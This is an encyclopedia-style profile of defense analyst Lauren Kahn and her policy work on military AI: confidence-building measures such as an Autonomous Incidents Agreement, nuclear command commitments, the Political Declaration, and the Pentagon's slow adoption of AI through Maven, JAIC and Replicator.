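# Lauren Kahn on military AI: confidence-building measures, adoption and human judgment

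## Who Lauren Kahn is and what the work is about

Lauren Kahn is an American defense analyst who studies how armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and what can go wrong when they do. She is a senior research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, and has worked on AI policy inside the US Defense Department. Since about 2020 she has written for academic journals and for policy outlets such as *Foreign Affairs*, *Lawfare* and *War on the Rocks*, often with Michael C. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). They write about defense AI, meaning any military use of AI, from sorting personnel files to finding targets.

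### Career

Kahn comes from Cleveland and studied international relations at Penn in the class of 2019 (Horowitz 2025, *Recent Work on Emerging Technologies and Global Politics*, a letter to colleagues). In her last year she was a student fellow at Perry World House, Penn's global policy institute. According to her student profile there, *Lauren Kahn*, her interests then ranged from refugee populations to the effect of scientific innovation on war.

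She stayed on as a research fellow. Perry World House's *2019–2020 Annual Report* (2020) lists her among the staff, and she was still there the following year. Horowitz was interim director when she started and became director in July 2020. In September 2019 the institute held a two-day colloquium on emerging technologies, where the organizers asked participants to set an AI "Doomsday Clock," with midnight meaning disaster. The participants set it at 2:45 in the afternoon. They were more worried about military competition. Nearly 88 percent thought an arms race over military AI was somewhat or very likely within 15 years, as Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues reported in *Policy Roundtable*, a set of essays that grew out of the meeting.

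Horowitz then announced a standing program on the subject, Perry World House's *Emerging Technologies and Global Politics Project*, which Kahn helped to launch. It had four lines of research: what makes the public and security officials willing to adopt new technologies, how those technologies affect deterrence, whether confidence-building measures could prevent accidental wars, and how general-purpose technologies change economic and military power. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an arrangement in which states share information or agree on conduct to lower the risk of unintended conflict, without necessarily limiting weapons. Most of what Kahn has published since falls under one of those four topics. Early on, she wrote an article on CBMs with Horowitz and Casey Mahoney, and another with Julia Ciocca on who takes the blame for a military accident when a machine was in control.

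She then moved to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, again as a research fellow. She was writing for it by February 2022, when it published her article on the Pentagon's shortage of technical talent. While there she also wrote *Risky Incrementalism* (2023), a long study of American defense AI for a research group at a German military university. According to its author's note, she was then taking a master's degree in computer and information technology at Penn, which she has since finished.

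Kahn moved to CSET in 2023 or later, and CSET then lent her to the Pentagon. Short biographies can obscure this order. The one printed with a 2026 article in LLRX, an online legal and technology journal, puts the Pentagon job in the past tense and does not mention that it was a loan. According to *Lauren Kahn*, her CSET staff page, CSET assigned her to the Defense Department under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and similar bodies for a limited time. The page is out of date and still describes the assignment as current.

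Neither biography dates the assignment, but other evidence narrows it down. The show notes to ChinaTalk's *Second Breakfast* (2025), a podcast with Kahn and Horowitz as guests, describe her as having worked with him at the Defense Department and as "now at CSET." Horowitz arrived at the Pentagon in April 2022 and must have left around the summer of 2024, because he wrote in July 2025 that he had been back at Penn for nearly a year. Their service therefore overlapped, and Kahn's began between 2023 and the summer of 2024. She had returned by June 2025 at the latest, when she and Horowitz published an attack on the Pentagon's budget process. CSET's *Fixing the Pentagon's Broken Innovation Pipeline* (2025) presented it as the work of its own analyst, and she is unlikely to have written it while working at the Pentagon. A CSET report of November 2024 also has her name on it, which may point to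 an earlier return, though a report can take months to appear.

### The Pentagon office

As deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, Horowitz headed the office Kahn joined. He described its work at a public event in January 2024, transcribed in *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. The Pentagon had first set up a small office for policy on AI, hypersonic missiles, directed energy and biotechnology. It then merged this with the force development office, which represents the policy staff in the annual budget process and works on the classified guidance that tells the services what to plan for. The merger was meant to let the people who wrote AI policy also take part in budget debates. A separate body, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence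 Office, was responsible for getting AI into use across the department.

Horowitz talked about three pieces of work. The first was the revision of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires several of the department's most senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding, with exemptions for cases such as defending a base against many missiles at once. Horowitz said that outsiders suspected the Pentagon of secretly building killer robots, while some officials inside it believed the directive banned autonomous weapons altogether. The second was Replicator, a drive to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The office checked that the chosen systems suited a strategy centered on China. The third was the Political Declaration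 on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of norms that the United States has asked other governments to endorse.

Kahn's own part in this is harder to establish. According to the LLRX biography, she worked with outside partners on national and international policies and norms for AI and autonomy, and with colleagues inside the department on turning strategy into budget decisions. This is plausible, since both kinds of work match what Horowitz said the merged office did. But no public document shows which texts she drafted or which negotiations she attended, so it would be a mistake to credit her with any of the three. She was also very likely still at the Council when the Pentagon issued the revised directive in January 2023.

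### The partnership with Horowitz

Horowitz was an established scholar before Kahn began to publish. His 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* introduced "adoption capacity," a military's ability to put new technologies and tactics into practice, and much of their joint writing applies that idea to AI. The two have been colleagues at Perry World House and in the Pentagon, and both were at the Council in early 2022. Since then they have written together from separate institutions. In the summer of 2025 they published four articles within a few weeks, two of them with a third author. The articles covered defense procurement, drones, that year's defense spending, and why nuclear weapons are a poor model for governing AI.

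Kahn and Horowitz nearly always agree in print, but because they work so closely, their agreement is one line of argument rather than two independent findings. Horowitz commented on *Risky Incrementalism* before publication, and both have worked in the office whose policies they now assess. Kahn has also produced work without him, including *Risky Incrementalism* and her studies of how people use automated systems.

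### What AI and autonomy mean here

In *Risky Incrementalism*, Kahn starts from the computer science definition of AI as the study of rational agents. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, such as a robot, a piece of code or a human being. Because AI in this sense can go into almost any machine or office routine, Kahn calls it a general-purpose technology and compares it to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular piece of equipment such as the Patriot missile. Horowitz uses the same comparison. Many of the military uses he listed at CSIS are clerical, including an Army project to gather officers' files for promotion boards. Others are closer to combat: surveillance, summarizing information for commanders with little time, and autonomous vehicles and weapons.

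Horowitz explained what the comparison means for strategy in a podcast interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*. Stealth aircraft had no commercial market, so armed forces had to pay for all the research, and the country that made the breakthrough kept a long lead. Because AI has an enormous commercial market, Horowitz expects knowledge of it to spread and the advantage to go to whoever learns to use it best, as Prussia did in 1870 when it beat France with railroads, rifles and telegraphs that, he says, Germans had not invented. He acknowledges a rival view, that the first laboratory to build an artificial general intelligence might shut everyone else out. He and Kahn answered in *Foreign Affairs* that the history of technology makes one decisive, irreversible breakthrough unlikely. Their argument relies on precedent, and its weak point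 is that no earlier general-purpose technology could do research on improving itself.

The Pentagon's own definition, from its 2018 AI strategy, is "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence." Kahn points out how much this takes in. Autopilots and missile guidance from the Second World War arguably qualify, along with facial recognition and deep learning. She therefore separates three terms that people often run together:

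- An automated system responds mechanically to an input. An early-warning system that sounds an alarm when its radar detects an aircraft is automated.
- An autonomous system carries out a task without continuous human direction, following instructions that its programmers wrote in advance. A surveillance drone that keeps itself on a preset route is autonomous, with or without AI.
- An AI-enabled system relies on AI for at least part of its task. The Tomahawk cruise missile is an old and simple case: it compares the view from its camera with stored images of the ground to find its way.

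The last two examples draw on an essay by Missy Cummings, then a professor at Duke University, in the roundtable that Horowitz and colleagues introduced. Cummings noted that the Tomahawk is highly accurate but cannot handle changes in the scene below it. She also said that the flight controls of military drones are not AI, because they run on fixed rules, but an autopilot could count as AI under Kahn's reading of the Pentagon's definition. Specialists can therefore disagree about whether the same aircraft contains AI, and any count of "AI weapons" depends on the definition used.

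"Uncrewed" means that nobody is aboard. In the article LLRX carried, Horowitz and Kahn discussed the first-person-view attack drones that Iranian-aligned groups have used against American forces. A human pilot steers these drones through something like a video game, so they are uncrewed but not necessarily autonomous. Gregory Allen, the host of the CSIS event, told Horowitz that once an enemy cuts the radio link by jamming it, a remotely piloted machine is either useless or autonomous.

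### Three positions and the question between them

Kahn takes three main positions in her work. With Horowitz and others, she argues that rival states should agree on rules and exchange information about military AI, so that a malfunction or a misread encounter does not grow into a war. In *Risky Incrementalism* and many later articles, she argues that the United States is too slow to bring AI into regular military use, and that the delay is itself a danger. Her third position is that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee safety, because operators can come to over-rely on a machine, even against contrary evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) show how this happens in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, using accidents with cars, airliners and air defenses. Kahn returned to the theme as sole author in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*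 (2025).

The question of whether a military can move quickly and safely at once connects the three. Kahn's emphasis has shifted. In the 2020 roundtable introduction, she, Horowitz and Christian Ruhl warned that countries that put speed first would field less reliable systems, and they told military leaders not to rush to fit AI into their organizations. Three years later she was urging the Pentagon to move faster, at what she called "responsible speed."

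The 2020 text already contained a way to reconcile the two: "Safety, after all, is another way of saying effectiveness," since nobody wants weapons to work more than the military does. In 2024 Horowitz, then an official, defended the revised directive in almost the same terms. The argument is convincing for a weapon that breaks down and endangers its own side, because its user has strong reason to pay for testing. It is less convincing for a weapon that works as designed and frightens an adversary into shooting first, or for one that is right so often that its crew stops checking it. A military in a hurry has much weaker reasons of its own to guard against either problem.

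## Rules between rivals to keep AI accidents from causing war

Because those incentives are weak, Kahn proposes that rival states agree on some rules in advance. She and her co-authors think that even enemies want to avoid a war neither decided to start, and that this shared interest is enough to support some modest agreements.

### Why a new technology makes rivals misread each other

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, based the underlying argument on historical analogies. Warfare has implicit rules, a rough shared sense of what counts as a routine patrol, a warning or an attack. A new technology can change those rules, but states cannot be certain how until they have used it in combat. In the meantime, two governments may guess differently, and the uncertainty itself becomes dangerous. States used CBMs to manage such problems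 during the Cold War. Talks about military AI could likewise teach governments some of what they would otherwise learn by fighting.

In the article, Horowitz and colleagues examined the Cold War conditions that produced the first CBMs and concluded that such measures would probably fail today unless states adapted them. One difference is that no AI incident has yet frightened governments as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their leaders' hotline in June 1963, less than a year after that crisis.

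In a 2021 article in *The Washington Quarterly*, Horowitz and Kahn urged the Biden administration to seek cooperation on military AI, which they thought could lower the risk of inadvertent conflict without eroding the US military lead. They worried about accidents, inadvertent escalation and unintentional conflict. In an accident, a machine does something nobody wanted, perhaps because it encounters a situation unlike its training data. Inadvertent escalation can happen even when the machine works perfectly. For example, a drone may follow its programming across a line that matters to the other side, which takes this for a deliberate provocation. Unintentional conflict is the war that can follow from either.

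The distinction matters because better testing prevents accidents but does little to stop a country from misreading a rival's patrol. That problem calls for rules of conduct and a quick way for countries to explain their actions. Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) that cooperating on testing also has a drawback, because a country that helps its rival test AI properly leaves the rival with better weapons.

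### From warships to autonomous systems

The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after five years of negotiation. Their ships had been harassing each other at sea. The agreement restricted dangerous maneuvers and harassment, set up ways for the navies to communicate about ship movements and the presence of submarines, and provided for regular consultation. It did not require either navy to give up ships or weapons. The agreement has a good reputation, but even its admirers claim only modest benefits. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, judges that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly."

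In *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (*Foreign Affairs*, June 2023), Kahn called for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement along the same lines. Existing military practice is based on a human being present, or at least making decisions in real time, so states have no established procedure to follow when an autonomous system causes an accident. Kahn wanted them to agree on basic guidelines for encounters and on a protocol for the aftermath that would assign responsibility and give leaders a way to back down. She thought the time was right because armed forces were already using AI in Ukraine, but rules could still shape future systems.

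Horowitz and Scharre had already proposed the idea, as an "international autonomous incidents agreement", in January 2021, more than two years before Kahn and in more detail. Their version would cover air and sea encounters in particular. States would share information about autonomous systems they planned to send into disputed areas, and their militaries would consult when questions arose, perhaps over a hotline. But Horowitz and Scharre listed it as one of many preliminary ideas and said they were not specifically advocating any of them. Kahn made it a recommendation and put more weight on what happens after an accident.

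Horowitz and Scharre also wrote that for such rules to last, breaking one should ideally hurt the state that breaks it. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for instance, gives enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the death. They contrasted this with prize law, the old code for stopping and seizing ships in wartime, which broke down in the First World War because submarines could not follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. A rule requiring an autonomous boat to answer every radio call could break down for the same reason if answering gave away its position.

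### The Reaper over the Black Sea

Kahn opened the *Foreign Affairs* article with a collision on March 14, 2023, when two Russian fighter jets intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper surveillance drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. In her account, the jets harassed the drone for nearly half an hour, flying close past it and dumping fuel on its wings and sensors. Then one jet clipped the drone's propeller, and the Americans controlling it had to crash it into the sea. Moscow later gave both pilots medals. Almendron's *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* reproduces part of this account.

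The Incidents at Sea Agreement covers military aircraft as well as ships, and it still applies between the United States and Russia. In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, wrote that dumping fuel and flying in front of the drone would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement did not protect the drone because nobody was aboard.

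A new agreement could have closed that gap, giving Washington a specific violation to complain about and a forum in which to do so. It is much less clear that it would have prevented the collision. The medals suggest that Moscow approved of the harassment, and Shugart warns that CBMs do not effectively constrain deliberate escalation.

The Black Sea collision also did not involve an autonomous system of the kind that worries Kahn, since people on the ground were directing the Reaper throughout. If the Reaper had been flying itself and had swerved into the jet, Russia would have had to decide whether this was an attack. The United States might not have known for hours why the drone had turned, and there would have been no procedure setting out what either side should disclose or to whom. An Autonomous Incidents Agreement is meant for that situation, so the collision shows only part of the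 need for one.

The incident also supports a more relaxed view, because the United States lost an expensive aircraft but no pilot, which made it easier to let the matter drop. Shugart thinks uncrewed systems can work as a "pressure-release valve", because states can fight over them without deaths that would lead to calls for revenge. But states may also take more risks with uncrewed systems for the same reason, so the net effect on the danger of war is uncertain.

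### Turning the idea into text

Very little detailed work on the subject existed when Kahn wrote. In 2023 a philanthropic fund gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an incidents agreement was feasible, and CNAS held a workshop for people from AI companies, governments, armed forces and universities. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, published by Founders Pledge, the organization behind the grant, reports that one participant believed the group had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for military AI than anyone had in all the years before.

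Shugart has made the most concrete proposals since then. He compared the existing agreements between the United States and China with what uncrewed craft do. A 2014 memorandum on air and sea encounters appears to exclude uncrewed warships by definition. It has a rule against commanders shining a laser at the other side's personnel, but none about blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming its control link. Its communication rules depend on radio equipment that an uncrewed boat may not carry. The multinational Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea also leaves out uncrewed vessels.

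Shugart describes three ways to fix this. The United States could declare that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft. It could negotiate small amendments with China. Or it could seek broader new agreements, including a signal that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and areas where such craft would operate only unarmed. His approach is less ambitious than a new treaty-like instrument and more likely to work, because navies already know the rules he wants to extend. But he reports that scenario exercises found such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis.

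### Nuclear weapons

Kahn's proposals on nuclear weapons are more specific than those on drones. In *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*, Kahn (2022) asked the nuclear powers to promise that a human will always give final confirmation before a launch and that they will not put nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms, especially autonomous ones. She thought a treaty was unlikely during the war in Ukraine and suggested a joint declaration by the five major nuclear powers instead.

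Her main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a computer warning of an American missile attack and reported it as an error. A fully automated system would have had no person to judge whether the warning was real. She argued that nuclear states would give up nothing by making the promise, because they all already kept humans in the process. In her account, even the Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter, passed the decision to junior officers and did not launch by itself. Horowitz (2026) notes that specialists still disagree about how Perimeter worked.

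The ban on uncrewed platforms needs careful wording because ballistic missiles are also uncrewed. Kahn distinguishes them by the human chain of command that launches them. Horowitz and Scharre define the ban more clearly, applying it to vehicles that can return, such as bombers and submarines. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-capable underwater drone under development, is hard to classify because it is closer to a torpedo than to a submarine.

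A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may also want automatic retaliation as a deterrent. Horowitz and Scharre point out that this might calm a crisis, because leaders who are sure of retaliating have less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. Horowitz (2026) names North Korea and Pakistan as states that might be tempted. The states most willing to make the promise are therefore the ones least likely to break it. The promise also offers little protection if the person confirming the launch believes a false alarm.

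Governments have adopted part of the idea. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but Russia was not part of the agreement.

### The Political Declaration and its decline

The United States already had a national policy to build on. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, it called itself "a transparent global leader" on such policies, in a statement quoted in Duke University's *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI* (2023). In *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use of AI* (*Lawfare*, 2024), Kahn thought the United States had wasted part of this early start. It had hoped to lead by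 example but had not pressed other countries to adopt similar policies. Its main forum for sharing good practice, the AI Partnership for Defense, had only 16 members.

She saw the Political Declaration as the correction. The United States presented it in February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to give each AI system explicit and well-defined functions and to make its methods auditable. A revision later that year cut the principles from 12 to 10. It added a warning about trusting machines too much and a passage on protecting civilians, but removed the commitment on nuclear weapons. Kahn hoped the nuclear powers would restore that commitment in a separate statement, which she called a potential "easy win."

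Kahn saw the Declaration's scope as its great advantage. Diplomats at the United Nations had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons since 2013, but those are a small part of military AI. Civilian agreements, such as the one from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, left out armed forces. The Declaration applied to all the military uses of AI that these efforts left out, from intelligence analysis to logistics.

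Kahn called the Declaration the most comprehensive CBM that states had agreed on for military AI. That is generous, because the Declaration is mainly a list of good practices for each country to apply to its own forces, while the Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how two rivals behaved toward each other. China, the rival that matters most to American planners, never joined the Declaration. Kahn was also assessing a project of Horowitz's Pentagon office.

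Support grew quickly at first. By Kahn's count, 31 states had endorsed the Declaration when Vice President Kamala Harris announced the list in November 2023, although the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) gives 32. There were 49 by January 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that the State Department held the first meeting of the endorsing states, by then 54, in March 2024, and that they planned three working groups. Horowitz (2026) puts the total at 60.

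The number now means little, because the United States stopped running the process when the administration changed in 2025, as Just Security reports. At the third REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the final document. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, counted 40 endorsements later that month, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 summit's document. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45.

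In 2023 Kahn told *WIRED*, in remarks that CSET reproduces, that these were "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to." Even the United States, their sponsor, no longer promotes them. Her case for American-led norms depended on continued American leadership, and a single election ended that leadership.

### Would China and Russia take part?

Some evidence suggests that China might accept narrower rules. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, publicly argued for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, citing the Incidents at Sea Agreement as his example. Shugart notes that Chinese military doctrine also stresses "effective control" of a crisis, and an accidental war would mean losing that control.

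But Shugart also writes that Chinese officials tend to treat military hotlines as a reward for American good behavior, and that they deliberately raise the sense of risk to discourage US operations near China. If he is right, rules that make encounters safer would take away a risk that Beijing finds useful. Kahn's argument works only if both sides fear an accident more than they value the threat of one. The United States and China have had agreements on military encounters since 1998, but dangerous encounters have continued.

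Agreements between hostile states can limit violence even when they fail to prevent it. India and China had several agreements covering their disputed border, but deadly clashes still broke out there in 2020. Both armies mostly avoided using firearms, as earlier agreements required, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced the number of deaths.

China has different objections to broad principles. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarizes the views of Jin, a Chinese expert who considers phrases such as "responsible use" too vague and fears that the framework would lock in Western dominance of the technology. Neither objection applies much to a rule about how close a drone may fly to a ship, so China is more likely to accept such a rule, negotiated between the two militaries, than another American list of principles. This approach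 looks less promising with Russia, which already has an incidents agreement with the United States and decorated the pilots who exploited the gap in it.

### Checking software from the outside

An inspector can count missiles, but nobody can tell how autonomous a drone is by looking at it, and no military will give its code to a rival. Horowitz and Scharre's partial solution is to write rules about what the machine does, which other states can observe. If a rule sets a minimum distance from foreign ships, other states can see a violation without knowing whether a pilot or a program caused it.

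Rules that depend on how autonomous a system is are much harder to police. Horowitz and Scharre considered having states mark their autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals, but noted that a marking is useful only if the state has good reason to be honest. "Levels of autonomy" are also unclear, especially in a machine that can switch between modes.

This is a problem for the procedure after an accident, the part of the agreement that Kahn stressed most. A government that says its drone malfunctioned may be telling the truth or making an excuse for an attack. The victim cannot check without seeing data that the owner will want to keep secret. Horowitz (2026) accepts that it is difficult to signal that a software failure was an accident, and he expects an agreement to work best in peacetime. Advance notice could help a little, since a warning that a system is being tested in a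 certain area is more believable than an excuse made afterward. Rules on conduct are the sounder part of the proposal, and states could adopt them for all uncrewed craft without agreeing on what counts as autonomous.

### Voluntary norms and the treaty

Many governments want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Kahn told *WIRED* that the Declaration could be a practical path toward binding agreement, and she wrote in *Lawfare* that the UN talks and the Declaration reinforce each other. Some governments, however, fear that voluntary principles let powerful states look responsible while avoiding a treaty.

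The treaty effort reached its deadline in November 2026, at a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. After a week, states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate," and by the early hours of the last day a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had also gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and also blames the United States for weakening the text.

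So far, none of this supports the hope that voluntary norms grow into law, and there is also little evidence that they displace it. Austria agreed to help chair the Declaration's working groups in 2024 and was still among the seven countries asking for treaty negotiations in 2026, so endorsing the Declaration had not ended its support for a treaty. The United States dropped the voluntary process and resisted the binding one. Under the current administration, it seems to object to international constraints whether or not they are binding.

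A treaty would also serve a different purpose. Its supporters want to limit machines that kill without human control, chiefly to protect people in war zones. Even if it fully achieved that, it might not include rules for how two navies should respond when an unarmed surveillance drone rams a ship.

Kahn's best reply to the lack of results is that confidence-building measures accumulate slowly. She traces the Cold War measures from President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal, which the Soviet Union rejected at the time, through the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement to the Helsinki accords of 1975. By that standard, three years is a short trial. But the Cold War measures accumulated because Washington and Moscow kept negotiating, whereas in 2026 Horowitz was still describing an Autonomous Incidents Agreement as something states could begin to negotiate.

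## Why the US military was slow to adopt AI, and what has changed

Two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin (2022) argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article *A Force for the Future* that if the United States adopted military AI too slowly, competitors could overtake it, and if it moved too fast, it might build systems that cause deadly accidents. They considered slowness the larger risk, but they still held the 2020 roundtable's view that unsafe AI is also ineffective.

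In a passage that the Atlantic Council reprints, they sought to reconcile the two by dividing the work into invention, incubation and implementation. They argued that the military should invent and experiment quickly, because mistakes at those stages do little harm, and address safety thoroughly when it puts a technology into service.

The 2022 article recommends care in moving from experiment to service, which is where most of the delay Kahn later described occurs. Her case for more speed therefore depends on showing that something other than safety work causes the delay. *Risky Incrementalism* (2023) contains her fullest account of what causes it.

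### The diagnosis

The Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg, which published the study, is part of GhostPlay, a project that develops AI for fast-moving defense operations and receives money from the German military's technology research center. The observatory therefore had a stake in military AI, though Kahn takes sole responsibility for the analysis.

Incrementalism here means taking small, cautious steps and running one-off projects instead of fielding AI widely. The study's phrase "deliberate incrementalism" comes from Spataro, Phillips-Levine and Tenbusch, whom Kahn quotes. They used it for AI projects that meet their requirements and pass their tests, but that the services then delay with long feasibility studies or cancel. If that description is accurate, the delay comes after the safety work and adds little to safety.

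Kahn blames much of the delay on how the Pentagon buys technology. Its procedures suit hardware, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that they work much more slowly for software. A new product also has to become a program of record, an acquisition program with its own continuing budget line. Many never do, and defense specialists call the gap between a working prototype or commercial product and a funded program the "valley of death."

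Kahn cites an estimate by William Greenwalt and Dan Patt that a technology took about five years on average to cross this gap in the early 1960s and can now take a decade or more. The comparison is rough because only the earlier figure is an average. It supports the claim that the Pentagon has slowed down, but because it covers military technology in general, it isn't evidence that AI fares worse than other inventions.

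The Pentagon's AI work was also spread across as many as 15 departments and organizations that funded or carried it out, often without formal coordination. As a result, they duplicated each other's projects and had uneven access to data. Training an algorithm to recognize vehicles or predict engine failures takes large amounts of well-labeled data, and an office can't do it if it can't get the data it needs from other offices.

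People with AI skills were also scarce. In a survey of 254 people with American doctorates in AI, only 31 percent said they would consider a government job. Respondents cited poor access to computing power and data, few chances to advance and limits on their research. But fewer than one in five had ever heard from a government recruiter, while four in five had heard from a large company. Some of the shortage may have been due to too little recruiting, which is cheaper to fix than pay or computing.

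Kahn's last explanation is cultural. Large bureaucracies prefer equipment they know, and some officers dislike that AI seems to move people further from decisions in battle. The military also had some reason to be wary. In the 1980s the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) put $1 billion into a program to build machine intelligence. The program delivered far less than promised, and the armed forces then largely avoided the field for years.

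### Maven, the X-47B and the search for a central office

Kahn divides the Pentagon's recent efforts into three periods, named after the organization that led each. The first began in April 2017 with Project Maven, a small team that used computer vision to find and classify objects in drone video during the campaign against the Islamic State. Google, a contractor, let its contract lapse after a public controversy. Even so, Maven had models working in combat operations by the end of its first year, and by 2020 the military was using it in several conflicts.

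Kahn credits the way the team worked. It had one well-defined problem and access to the people who would use the software, and it worked deliberately to clean and label its data. It also had to fit its algorithms into existing programs of record in 90-day "sprints," so it faced the valley of death from the start.

The X-47B had the opposite fate. It came from a joint Air Force and Navy effort, begun in the early 2000s, to build autonomous aircraft for surveillance and strikes. It could land on an aircraft carrier and refuel in the air. In Kahn's account, the Air Force saw the aircraft as a threat to the F-35 fighter and left the program, and the Navy cancelled it a few years later after an internal dispute. Her claim that these aircraft often outperformed crewed ones comes from Spataro and his co-authors, who were hardly neutral, since their article called aviators the biggest threat to carrier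 aviation.

Kathleen Hicks was deputy secretary of defense from 2021 to January 2025, and Aaron Sherman wrote her speeches. In *Move Fast and Scale*, published in June 2026, they recall how the Navy scaled back its planned carrier drone until it became a refueling tanker, the MQ-25 Stingray. They report the common view that the drone met cultural resistance, but allow that the Navy's decisions may have been the wisest course. The Navy still kept an uncrewed aircraft for a job that did not compete with its fighters.

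This helps to explain why Maven succeeded. Maven took over the tedious work of watching video, and no service had built its identity or budget around that work. A pilotless strike aircraft, by contrast, threatened both. This suggests that resistance depends more on what a system would replace than on whether it contains AI.

In 2018 the Pentagon tried to build on Maven by creating the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as a central hub. Two of its first projects were disaster relief and predicting when equipment would need maintenance. The center drew money and attention to AI, but its work was split between writing algorithms itself and helping the services write theirs, and it had no power to make them cooperate. In 2022 the Pentagon merged it with two other offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which put AI and data under one leader. Kahn thought this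 could be "game-changing," though the office was less than a year old when she wrote.

### How well the figures hold up

Kahn cites a GAO count of nearly 700 Pentagon AI projects in fiscal 2021 to show how little AI had spread. Only 17 of 88 major weapons systems had an AI project clearly identified with them. These figures fit her view that the military ran many AI experiments but put few into wide use. But most of the projects were not yet tied to a particular system and could have served several, so the count of 17 partly reflects how well the Pentagon kept its records. It also excludes office software, which accounts for much of defense AI.

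The Pentagon's 2023 budget request included $130.1 billion for all research and development, with the AI share undisclosed, according to the funding chapter of Kahn's study. Earlier in the study, she describes the whole sum as research and development money for emerging technologies, including AI. A better guide to AI spending is Stanford University's estimate, which she also cites, of about $5 billion in 2021 for unclassified research programs that specified AI or machine learning. That is around 4 percent of the $130.1 billion, although the two figures come from different years.

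Kahn also wrote that Alpha Dogfight, a DARPA contest in which an algorithm beat a human pilot in a simulated air battle, had not led to any implementations. That understated the technology's progress. In December 2022, as she was finishing the study, the same DARPA program put AI agents in control of a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. In 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. But it remains a test aircraft, so her point about fielding still holds.

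### Replicator as a test

The next attempt to cross the valley of death was Replicator, the drive to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Three weeks after Hicks announced it, Kahn (2023) welcomed it in *Scaling the Future* as a possible escape from "risky incrementalism." She hoped its method would later be used to bring other technologies into service. She also foresaw trouble with production, slow budgets and services unwilling to change how they fight. She recommended choosing one system that was ready, funding it and announcing it, to show industry and the bureaucracy an early win.

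Hicks instead announced Replicator before choosing any systems, partly so that opponents inside the Pentagon could not weaken the plan first, and she kept most details secret from China. The Pentagon named one of the chosen systems in May 2024, and deliveries began within weeks.

The program had probably fallen short of its goal by the August 2025 deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defense official who said hundreds of systems had been fielded by that summer. T.S. Allen, who had directed the program's first phase, gave a similar figure for the period up to his departure early that summer but added that thousands more were on contract, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Hicks and Sherman left office in January 2025 and say they do not know whether the Pentagon met the goal.

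Kahn had written that AI, robotics and autonomy were mature enough for safe and reliable use in military operations. But Responsible Statecraft, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, and others were unfinished or existed only as a concept. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could direct large numbers of different drones. Bureaucracy did not cause all of these problems, and faster buying would not have fixed them.

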